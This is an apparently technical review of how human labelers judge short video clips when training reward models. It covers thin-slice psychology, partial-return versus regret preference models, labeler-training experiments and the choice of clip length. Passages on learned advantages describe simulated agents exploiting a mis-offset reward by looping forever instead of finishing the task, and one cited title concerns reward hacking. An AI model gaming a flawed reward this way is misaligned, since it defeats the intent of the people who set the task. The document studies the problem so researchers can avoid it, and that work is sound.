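Kahneman's participants rated their own pain from memory, which is very different from comparing two clips of a robot. Memory is less likely to distort a 1.5-second clip that loops on the screen, and duration neglect hardly matters when both clips are the same length. The peak-end rule seems more likely to apply to longer segments and whole episodes.

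*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested how the choice of moments changes a viewer's opinion of an agent. In the experiment, 77 people watched highlights of three agents with different abilities playing the video game Frogger, and judged how well each could play. Some highlights showed only moments that the agent rated as favorable, others only unfavorable ones, and others a mixture. People who saw only unfavorable or uncertain moments underestimated the best agent. Highlights of only favorable moments also gave a partly wrong picture, and mixing favorable and unfavorable moments generally gave a more accurate one.

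The viewers' confidence hardly depended on which highlights they saw, so they had little sense of when a selection had misled them. They were slightly more confident after a sequence in which the agent went from a difficult situation to a favorable one, and these sequences gave a reasonable idea of how the agents compared. The study doesn't show that viewers applied the peak-end rule, because the researchers chose the moments and the viewers didn't have to pick them out of a longer recording.

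### More time to think

A judge can need more time to see more of the behavior or to think about what is already visible. Experiments on clip length often vary both together. In *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*, Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues had people explain their ratings of classroom videos. Those who saw 30 seconds relied mostly on quick associations, and their first impressions tended not to change. Those who saw ten minutes also used slower reflection, which may have changed their first impressions. They had both more to see and more time to think, so either could explain the difference.

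Giving labelers more time to think about the same clip would be easy, but the best-known evidence suggests that it could backfire if they spend the time looking for reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. The ratings correlated with those of expert tasters at .55 for students who only rated the jams and at .11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In a second experiment, 243 students rated college courses, and analyzing reasons again lowered agreement with expert opinion.

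Ben Newell and David Shanks question the jam result in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they may have been struggling to remember the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to be conclusive. Newell and Shanks add that agreeing less with experts doesn't always mean choosing worse.

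In 2010 Ambady tested the idea on thin slices of teachers. One group rated each teacher immediately. A second counted backward from 1,000 by nines while watching, a third spent a minute listing reasons before rating, and a fourth waited a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which did about equally well, so the harm came from producing reasons rather than from the delay.

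Ambady and Gray had already found signs of the same effect in *On Being Sad and Mistaken* (2002). People in a sad mood judged teachers less accurately from thin slices, possibly because sadness makes people deliberate more. Giving sad participants a distracting task raised their accuracy again. In both experiments on teachers, though, accuracy probably meant agreeing with students' evaluations. Giving reasons might therefore make a judge worse at predicting what students like but no worse at recognizing good teaching.

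Other findings suggest that careful thought can help. In Ma-Kellams and Lerner's *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?*, participants wrote about a time when either systematic thought or intuition had served them well. Those who wrote about systematic thought were then better at reading others' emotions, and about twice as accurate according to Pacific Standard's *Should You Trust Your Gut When Judging Emotions?* The participants were judging partners they had just met in mock interviews, as Danvers explains, so they had more to think about than a ten-second silent clip provides.

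The largest experiment found practically no difference in accuracy between judgments made with the gut and with the head. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate*, 380 users of a quiz app watched short videos in which strangers introduced themselves, then answered questions about them. In each round, the app told users which way to decide. They answered about 2.3 seconds faster when told to use their gut. With 21,739 judgments, the result is precise enough to rule out a difference in accuracy of more than about two percentage points. The users didn't have to write down reasons, so the experiment doesn't contradict Ambady's.

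Distraction hasn't reliably helped people choose either. In an early study of "unconscious thought", 60% of people who were distracted with anagrams picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Newell and Shanks report that a later experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction in any of the conditions tested.

Warning people about a bias may not help much. For their 1981 paper, subtitled "Forewarned is not forearmed", Christopher Wetzel, Timothy Wilson and James Kort repeated the experiment with the warm and cold instructor and told some students about the halo effect in advance. Those students still showed the effect.

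More specific help is more promising. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned best from information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue relates to the criterion. This fits the success of Gargani and Strong's rubric, which specified what raters should look for in a lesson.

Lyu and colleagues built similar help into a labeling tool. It marked collisions and other important moments in each video and showed how unusual a clip was on features such as path length. In a test with 42 people, each labeling 105 pairs, those who used the tool labeled more consistently and reported noticing more details than those with an ordinary interface, but they also took longer. Consistency is only one part of the lens equation, so the tool could have made people more consistent without leading them to rely on better features.

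These results give developers little reason to ask labelers for a written justification before they choose between two responses. Asking afterward would avoid the problem on that pair, though it could still change how a labeler approaches the next one.

### Cues that work for people but not for agents

The validity of a cue is a correlation within a particular population, so it can change when the population does. People usually become smooth at a task by practicing it, which also makes them better at it, so smoothness is a good sign of skill in people. But a developer can make a robot smooth without making it skillful, for example by adding a penalty for jerky movement to its reward.

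Suppose 100 people pour water and half of them are skilled. Of the 50 skilled people, 40 move smoothly, and of the 50 unskilled people, 10 do. Then 80% of the smooth pourers are skilled, and the correlation between smoothness and skill is .60. Now suppose developers train 100 policies with a penalty for jerky movement, and half of the policies are good. If 48 of the good policies and 45 of the bad ones are smooth, only 52% of the smooth policies are good, and the correlation is .12. A judge who learned about smoothness from watching people would rely on it far too much when judging these policies.

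A cue is more likely to carry over from people to robots when physics connects it to the outcome. A robot whose weight is too far forward will fall for the same reason a person would. A confident manner is less likely to carry over. In people it may come from past success, but a robot arm may move without pausing because its controller never pauses, even when the plan is bad.

How well looking human indicates skill depends on which players are being compared. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) collected 3,049 comparisons of videos of players attempting open-ended tasks in Minecraft, such as building a house that matches a village. For each pair, judges said which player did better and which was more humanlike. The 17 players included two human experts, who scored far above every program, so looking human was probably an excellent sign of skill in that group. The cue could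 be much weaker if only programs were compared, or if a program were trained to imitate the way humans look around.

Training on labels can change the population of policies being judged. If labelers favor smooth movement, the reward model will probably learn to reward it, and the next policies will be smoother whether or not they are better.

### Predictions for short clips

With the lens model, researchers can define precisely what it means for labelers to rely too much on a feature. In a simulator, a researcher could measure features of both clips in each pair, then use them to fit one model that predicts the difference in true reward and another that predicts the labeler's choice. Labelers overweight a feature if it has more weight, relative to the other features, in the second model than in the first. Lyu and colleagues' list of 11 features that people consider in robot-arm videos, such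 as collisions and the smoothness of the path, would be a good starting point.

Labelers will probably give too much weight to a steady gait, because they can see it within a second and associate it with skill. The nearest test is Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a robot arm, in which a pause lowered ratings of competence even though the path stayed the same. But a wobble is more likely to matter for a robot that can fall than for an arm.

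Raters are also likely to give humanlike motion too much weight when a robot can succeed by moving in a way that people wouldn't. There is little direct evidence for this. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people who had judged a robot's handwriting leaned toward preferring humanlike behavior (3.76 on a scale of 1 to 5) but were more neutral about trust (3.24). They were stating a general attitude, and the study didn't test whether they would choose a humanlike movement over a more successful one. The answers that Milani and colleagues collected could show how closely the two judgments are related.

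Visible progress toward a goal will probably impress labelers even when the agent is heading for a dead end, because the clip stops before the dead end appears. The confidence of viewers who watched the Frogger sequences is consistent with this, although it was reasonably well founded. Labelers are also likely to give too much weight to a good final frame when the task rewards every moment equally. Favoring a good final frame may be sensible in tasks with a definite goal, since it shows how close the agent has come.

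Labelers will probably give too little weight to effort, because a video doesn't show how much power a motor uses or how hard a gripper squeezes. Lyu and colleagues' participants said they would consider both if they had the information.

Risk is also hard to see, because most risky behavior turns out fine. If carrying a can along the edge of a table leads to a drop one time in 20, then 19 clips out of 20 will show a successful delivery. An instruction to consider only what happens in the clip, like the one Christiano's contractors received, would make this worse, because a labeler who followed it strictly would ignore a danger that caused no harm.

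Raters will probably give too little weight to side effects that are small, brief or away from the main action. One of Lyu and colleagues' 12 participants overlooked a minor collision between the can and the table, though it was visible on the screen. This is a single case, but it involved the kind of event that participants said they cared about most.

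## What people express when they compare two short clips

The standard way of training a reward model assumes that labelers compare clips by their summed reward, or partial return. Thin-slice research suggests otherwise, because judges use a clip to form an impression of what a person is like in general. A labeler who sees a robot lean forward may likewise be judging whether it is about to fall.

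In 2022, Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available.

### Partial return and regret

Under the partial return model, the probability that a labeler prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

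This is the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form. The regret model keeps the logistic curve but changes what goes into it. It needs the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, which is the most reward an agent could expect from that state onward if it made the best choices. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

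$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

Regret is the highest total reward the agent could have earned from the start of the clip onward, minus the sum of what it earned during the clip and the most it can still earn afterward. It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise.

The 2022 paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −10, a scrape has a reward of −1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial return model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car heading for the wall. The first car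 began with a value of 0 and ended with a value of −10, so its regret is 10. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that practically everyone will prefer the escape. The researchers suspect that most readers would prefer it too, though they didn't test this example.

The two models differ most when reward stays constant until the end of a task, as in chess or soccer. Every chess clip that ends before the final move has a partial return of zero, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer a blunder or a brilliant move. The same happens when an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4.

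Most of this disagreement comes from cutting the behavior into clips. If two full trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results, the start values cancel and no reward remains to be earned. The two models then make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole trajectories partly because simulated labels based on the partial return of short segments don't match human judgments.

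### The delivery experiment

The researchers built a game to find out which model describes people better. In the game, a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock costs $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, worth $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Participants recruited online learned these amounts and played several rounds. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each usually showing three moves.

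The researchers collected data from 143 people. They removed 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. Hitting a sheep is bad under either model, so the second filter probably didn't determine which model did better, but it left an unusually careful group.

To test whether the start and end of a clip mattered apart from partial return, the researchers first looked at pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount. People tended to favor the van whose position had improved more, with a correlation of about .3.

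The researchers then used the cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted the choices. They also fitted a more flexible model that could give any weight to the start value, the partial return and the end value. The last column of the table converts the loss into a rough typical probability that the model gave to the choice people made.

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value | Loss | Probability of actual choice |
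|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. The size of the gap depends on the clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models.

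The fitted weights are more informative than the ranking. People counted where the van ended up almost as much as what it earned along the way, which is strong evidence that they looked beyond the clip. But they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model requires, so an agent can get credit for a fortunate starting position. Suppose two vans both make perfect moves and earn the same amount, but one starts in a position worth $5 more. Their regrets are equal, yet the fitted weights predict people will choose the van with the better start about 67% of the time.

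The regret model also did better when the researchers used the human preferences to learn a reward function. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, it produced a near-optimal policy more often, and with larger sets both models always produced one. The flexible model predicted people's choices better but never beat the regret model on this test.

### Why the choice of model matters

The partial return model would have done much worse if the researchers hadn't added certain clips. With only the first 1,437 preferences they collected, it led to a policy that scored −12.7 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. With the same data, the regret model led to a policy that scored 0.999.

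Comparisons between clips of the same length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, however many comparisons people make. If the reward for every step rises by $c$, the partial return of any clip with $n$ steps rises by $cn$. The partial returns of two clips of the same length rise equally, so the difference between them, and the predicted preference, stays the same.

Yet adding a constant to every reward can reverse the best policy. An agent that loses 1 point per step should reach the goal quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, so it should avoid the goal and keep moving forever. This doesn't happen if every episode has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every total. Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes, which may have protected their method from this error.

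The delivery researchers fixed the problem by adding clips in which the van finished in fewer than three moves, and by setting the reward after the game ends to zero. This anchors the scale, but it assumes that labelers see no value in finishing early, such as being able to start another job.

Preferences based on partial return also depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize otherwise. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize is more than 10. A labeler who always prefers the better outcome will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The labels therefore can't show whether the agent should gamble.

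With chance involved, the definition of regret has to compare actions rather than outcomes:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. With a prize of 11, a labeler who judged by regret would prefer both gambling clips to the safe one, even the clip in which the agent lost. With a prize of 9, that labeler would prefer the safe clip to either gambling clip.

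In practice labelers are inconsistent, and this can help. If they make fewer mistakes when the difference between two clips is large, how often they make mistakes gives some information about the size of the prize. But this wasn't always enough in simulations with artificial labelers. When a gamble won 1,000 or lost 50, inconsistent labels based on partial return didn't produce a near-optimal policy in any of ten grids, while labels based on regret did in all ten.

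These are problems of identifiability. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited labels that follow it would always be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The researchers proved that regret has this property. Clips with zero regret, the lowest possible, contain only optimal actions, so a complete ranking of clips shows which actions are optimal in every state. The proof assumes that labels follow regret and does not show that people label clips this way.

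### Mistaking regret for reward

If people don't judge by partial return, why do methods based on it work so well? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They ask what happens if labelers judge by regret but the algorithm interprets their choices as based on sums of reward.

The answer depends on the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Both preference models are therefore logistic functions of the difference between the two clips' sums. A network trained in the standard way learns whatever quantity people were in effect adding up. If they judged by regret, it learns the advantage, which the developer then uses as the reward.

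This mistake is harmless if the advantage is learned perfectly. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always choosing the best action, and the best policies are unchanged. Learning may even be easier, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good instead of waiting for its consequences. But the second round of training is unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest score.

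A learned advantage always contains errors, and these can be serious because the labels don't determine its constant offset. In the task where the agent loses 1 point per step, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. The network fits the labels equally well if it adds 1.5 to both. A step forward then earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and never has a reason to finish. If every such loop loses points instead, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue.

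Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs. Using the advantage as reward sometimes did worse than simply choosing the highest-scoring action, and whether the best loop gained or lost points was a good predictor of when this happened. Adding clips that continued past the end of the task brought the top score in each state closer to zero and greatly improved the results, but didn't remove the bias entirely.

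The simulations used small grids and artificial labelers who judged by regret. The human labelers in the delivery experiment adjusted for the starting position only half as much, so a network trained on their choices would learn a mixture of the advantage and a measure of how promising a situation looks. The proof that the mistake is harmless doesn't apply to that mixture.

The same analysis might change how we interpret chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next answer, without counting the effect on later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because the labeler has then already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, but the second requires labelers to foresee where a conversation is going, which is a lot to expect from someone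 comparing two answers.

### Teaching labelers to fit the model

A developer could instead keep the formula and try to get people to make choices that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, mostly with the delivery game.

The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. The second was to teach people to calculate one of these measures, with practice pairs and feedback, before they labeled anything. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgments based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgments based on regret.

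The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target model's prediction.

| Method | Target | People per group | Control | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed values | Partial return | 39–42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed values | Regret | 42–43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
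| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the values had a large effect, but a developer can do this only if the true reward is already known, in which case labelers are unnecessary. Even when people saw the values, they chose against them about a quarter of the time.

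Training worked nearly as well in the original game. It's hard to say how much of the effect came from the lessons, because the trained groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest "score so far". When people moved to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, training in partial return still had a strong effect, but training in regret had none.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. In the new game, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than people trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and felt less able to calculate the measure they had been taught. Yet they agreed more with the rule (6.6 against 4.8). People seem to find regret a more sensible standard than partial return, but harder to apply deliberately.

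Changing the question is the easiest method, but it had a significant effect only for partial return. Even with the "immediate outcomes" question, about a third of choices were inconsistent with partial return. The similar instruction given to Christiano's contractors may therefore have reduced forecasting without eliminating it.

Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random location, so that a good decision could have a bad result. Asking about decision-making again did not move people's choices toward regret. The researchers expected a different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider how well things had turned out, including luck. It significantly shifted their choices toward regret instead, which shows that even researchers who study preference questions can misjudge how people will understand one.

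Most of the methods improved the learned rewards, including regret training in the new game, where people's choices had hardly changed. Training in partial return made the results worse in the original game, because few of the randomly chosen clips ended early enough to determine the missing constant. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of the right kind improved those results.

The smaller groups limit what these experiments can establish. Nine or ten people each labeled about 50 pairs, and the statistical tests treated the labels as independent, although one person's choices tend to be similar. The control groups, which received no special instructions, may provide the most dependable result. In every comparison between the two models, their choices matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the 2022 finding with new participants.

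### When labelers don't know the best move

The regret model assumes that labelers can recognize optimal behavior. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this assumption will be less true where labelers lack expertise. The researchers designed the delivery game so that bad moves were obvious but the best move was often hard to find. Regret still predicted choices better than partial return, so the model can be useful even when people's knowledge is imperfect.

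But the participants could see the whole map, had learned the price of everything on it, and had driven the van themselves. Someone watching 1.5 seconds of a simulated robot has never controlled it, can't see what lies ahead, and may have no idea how fast it could go. That labeler has to compare the robot's stride with their own idea of good running, because they don't know what the best possible stride would be. Their idea may come from watching people, in which case smoothness and a humanlike gait will influence the label.

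Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that makes room for such beliefs. They suggest that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_t r_t + \hat{V}(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the reward the labeler expects after the clip ends, whether or not the expectation is correct. This is close to what thin-slice research would suggest, because the labeler combines what happened with a forecast. Suppose two clips contain equal reward, and a labeler expects the smoother robot to earn 3 more points than the other robot afterward. If choices follow the logistic formula, the labeler will pick the smoother robot 95% of the time, even if it goes on to earn 3 points less.

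An algorithm that interprets this choice as partial return will assign reward to smoothness itself, though the labeler may have cared only about distance and been wrong about how to achieve it. Marklund and Van Roy show that if choices follow their model, an algorithm can still infer the person's goals, whatever the person believes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

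There is less evidence that people follow this model. The delivery study tested a similar one that added the partial return to the true value of the final position and ignored the start. When the researchers learned rewards from the human preferences, the regret model did at least as well as this one at every training set size. However, the test used correct values rather than people's beliefs. The two may have been similar in a simple game, but they could be very different for robots.

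*SP3O* (2026) takes a position between partial return and regret, arguing that viewers can use a segment to predict what comes next without knowing the best policy.

Robot clips would be a better test of these models than another grid. After choosing between two clips, labelers could predict how far each robot would get in the next ten seconds. If they judge by partial return, their predictions should not help explain their choices once the reward within the clips is accounted for. If they are forecasting, the predictions should help, and the simulator could then show how often the forecasts were wrong.

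## How long a segment should be

With a longer clip, the labeler has to guess less about what happens next. But a longer clip also takes more time to watch, and it makes it harder for the reward model to learn which moment led to the label. The best length depends on the size of each effect.

### Clip length in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, though they give no figures for this. When clips were very short, people spent a while working out what was going on. With longer clips, the time they took rose roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true, and settled on one to two seconds.

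Lengthening a very short clip adds relatively little labeling time if the labeler needs a fixed amount of time to take in each scene. Suppose a labeler needs two seconds for that, plus one second for each second of video. Tripling a clip from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds then raises the labeling time from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, which is 1.4 times as long. Tripling a clip from 10 to 30 seconds raises it from 12 to 32 seconds, which is about 2.7 times as long.

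The researchers also tried replacing clips with single frames on the simulated robots. The results were much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. A computer supplied the labels in this test by looking up the true reward, so the result shows that the reward model learns less from a comparison of single frames even when the labeler makes no mistakes. It doesn't show whether people can judge movement from a still image. For the Atari games, the researchers say that longer clips were often easier for people to compare because they gave more context.

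### Robots and Qbert

Clips of about the same length worked well for simulated robots but badly for one of the games. After 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient as labels calculated from the true reward, depending on the robot task. The exception was a robot called Ant, for which human labels were more efficient, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. These results come from one run per task with human labels, and one of the researchers labeled the clips for two of the tasks.

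In Qbert, the player scores by changing the color of blocks and must avoid enemies and the edge. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agent couldn't beat the first level. With labels calculated from the game's score, it learned more slowly than an agent trained on the real reward but eventually did nearly as well. So the clips contained enough information to learn from, but people seem to have had trouble using it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short Qbert clips are confusing. They also mention inconsistency between contractors and uneven labeling as problems for the Atari games generally, and these may have contributed.

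The contrast fits the finding that people judge others well from short excerpts when the quality being judged is visible, frequent and stable. Most of the robots had to move to the right or stay upright. Nearly every clip shows whether a robot is doing that, and a robot that runs well in one clip will probably run well in the next. The researchers had also removed a penalty for using large forces because labelers couldn't see it. The near parity was therefore found on tasks that suited short clips.

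In Qbert, the value of a move depends on which blocks still need changing and where the enemies are going. An agent can play well for several seconds and then jump off the edge. A labeler who sees a 1.7-second clip has to work out the state of the board before judging the move. If this explanation is right, longer clips would have helped, but Christiano and colleagues don't report trying them on Qbert.

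In Enduro, a racing game, labelers tended to compensate for the short clips by favoring any progress toward passing another car. Agents rarely pass a car by chance, so the true reward gives them little to learn from at first. The agent trained on the labels outperformed one trained on the true reward with a similar algorithm. Looking beyond the clip helped here because getting closer to a car leads to passing it.

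### Calculated labels

Artificial labelers let researchers vary clip length without also varying how well people understand the clip. An appendix to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes such a test on 30 versions of the delivery game, with clips of 1 to 20 moves. The researchers measured how often the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy, then calculated the rank correlation between clip length and that frequency.

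| Artificial labelers judge by | Random errors in labels | Average rank correlation | Apparent benefit of longer clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | .80 | Large |
| Partial return | Yes | .51 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | No | .25 | None (not significant) |
| Regret | Yes | .47 | Very small |

This makes sense because a label based on regret already reflects where the clip leads, so showing more of the consequences adds little. A labeler who counts only what happens within the clip needs to see the consequences. The human participants in the delivery game fell between the two, so longer clips would probably have helped them somewhat.

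The test favored long clips because it kept the number of comparisons fixed, so the 20-move datasets contained 20 times as much behavior to watch as the one-move datasets. The artificial labelers that judged by regret also had exact figures for the reward still available after each clip, which no person would have for an unfamiliar robot.

When the total footage is fixed, the mathematics can favor short segments. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into m equal segments and suppose that a person gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They prove an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses while it is still learning. The limit contains the factor

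$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one step. With 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.1, the factor is 148 for one segment, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. Other parts of the limit also depend on m, but the exponential usually dominates. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

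Rating an episode in segments can make it easier to tell policies apart, because the logistic curve relating reward to approval flattens out at high rewards. Suppose one policy earns 5 per episode and a better one earns 6. If people rate whole episodes, they approve of the first policy 99.3% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time, so it takes many ratings to tell the two apart. If they rate tenths of an episode, worth 0.5 and 0.6, they approve 62% and 65% of the time. When people report a segment's total reward instead of giving a thumbs up or down, the number of segments makes little difference.

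Comparing two clips partly avoids this problem, because whatever reward the clips have in common cancels out. But if one policy is steadily better, the difference in reward between the clips grows with their length. Once the clips are long enough, every labeler picks the same one, and the labels no longer show how much better it is.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, reach the same conclusion for tasks with too many possible situations to list. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut, and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee. That result assumes people judge a segment equally well wherever it begins and ends. Du and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to rate a recognizable event, such as a car passing through an intersection, and equal segments would often split such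 an event.

### A formula for the trade-off

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying assume that a labeler adds the reward within a clip to a forecast of what follows. They then ask how far an estimate of a policy's value could be from the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \le B\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $L$ is the length of a clip in steps, $N$ is the total number of steps the labelers can watch, and $\nu$ is the largest error they can make in their forecasts. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

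The first term is sampling error. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the discounted total from the start of a clip onward is between 0 and $B$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and $B$ is within $B\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$. Assmus and his coauthors take the number of clips to be $N/(2L)$, and substituting this for $n$ gives the first term. It grows with $L$ because the same viewing budget covers fewer clips when they are longer.

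The second term is the labeler's forecasting error. The forecast applies only from the end of the clip, where discounting has reduced its weight to $\gamma^{L-1}$, so these errors matter less when clips are longer.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\nu$ is 5. The true value is then between 0 and 10.

| Clip length (steps) | Forecasting error | Total error, N = 10,000 | Total error, N = 1,000 |
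|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.61 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2.54 | 3.86 |
| 21 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 3.39 |
| 34 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 3.70 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 6.07 |

The best length is 34 steps with the larger budget and 21 with the smaller one. A developer who has little viewing time available should use shorter clips and accept more forecasting error. Any length from 10 to 34 steps comes within about 14% of the best result for the smaller budget, so the exact length isn't critical. *SP3O* trains a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, so the formula is only a rough guide for developers who use a reward model.

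The researchers tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and repeated the training 4,000 times with different random seeds. The best clip length grew with the budget, as the formula predicts.

This is weaker support than it seems, because a computer simulated the preferences and scored each clip by the discounted reward the robot actually earned from the clip's first step onward, including any reward earned after the clip ended. A longer clip therefore couldn't make the label more accurate, so something other than forecasting error probably produced the pattern. One possible cause is that clip length also determines how many of the robot's actions the algorithm credits for each label.

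### How large the forecasting errors are

The best length depends on $\nu$, which the formula takes as given. With the larger budget, the best length is 15 steps if $\nu$ is 1 and 41 steps if $\nu$ is 10. If labelers could forecast perfectly, one step would be enough.

Thin-slice research gives a rough idea of how good such forecasts might be. If forecasts correlate with outcomes at $r$, even using them as well as possible leaves errors $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as those from guessing the average every time. The errors are 92% as large at .39, the average correlation in the 1992 meta-analysis, and still 65% as large at .76, the correlation in the teacher study. If people forecast the behavior of robots about as well as they judge strangers, clips should be long enough that little depends on the forecast.

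The best clip length also depends on whether the errors lean in one direction. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every forecast is wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If each forecast is instead equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, most of the errors cancel. With five-step clips and the larger budget, labelers see 1,000 clips, and the typical contribution of the errors falls from 3.28 to about 0.10. Very short clips then become the best choice.

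Under the formula, the argument for longer clips therefore depends mostly on errors that labelers share. Shared errors cancel out in a comparison unless they affect some clips more than others, as a bias toward smooth movement would. Zhou and colleagues found that viewers rated a robot arm as less competent when it paused, which suggests that such uneven errors exist. Nobody seems to have measured how large they are in labelers' forecasts.

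The formula also assumes that labelers add up the reward within a clip without error, however long the clip is. If they mainly remember the best moment and the ending, longer clips introduce new errors, and the formula overstates the benefit of length.

### Rare failures

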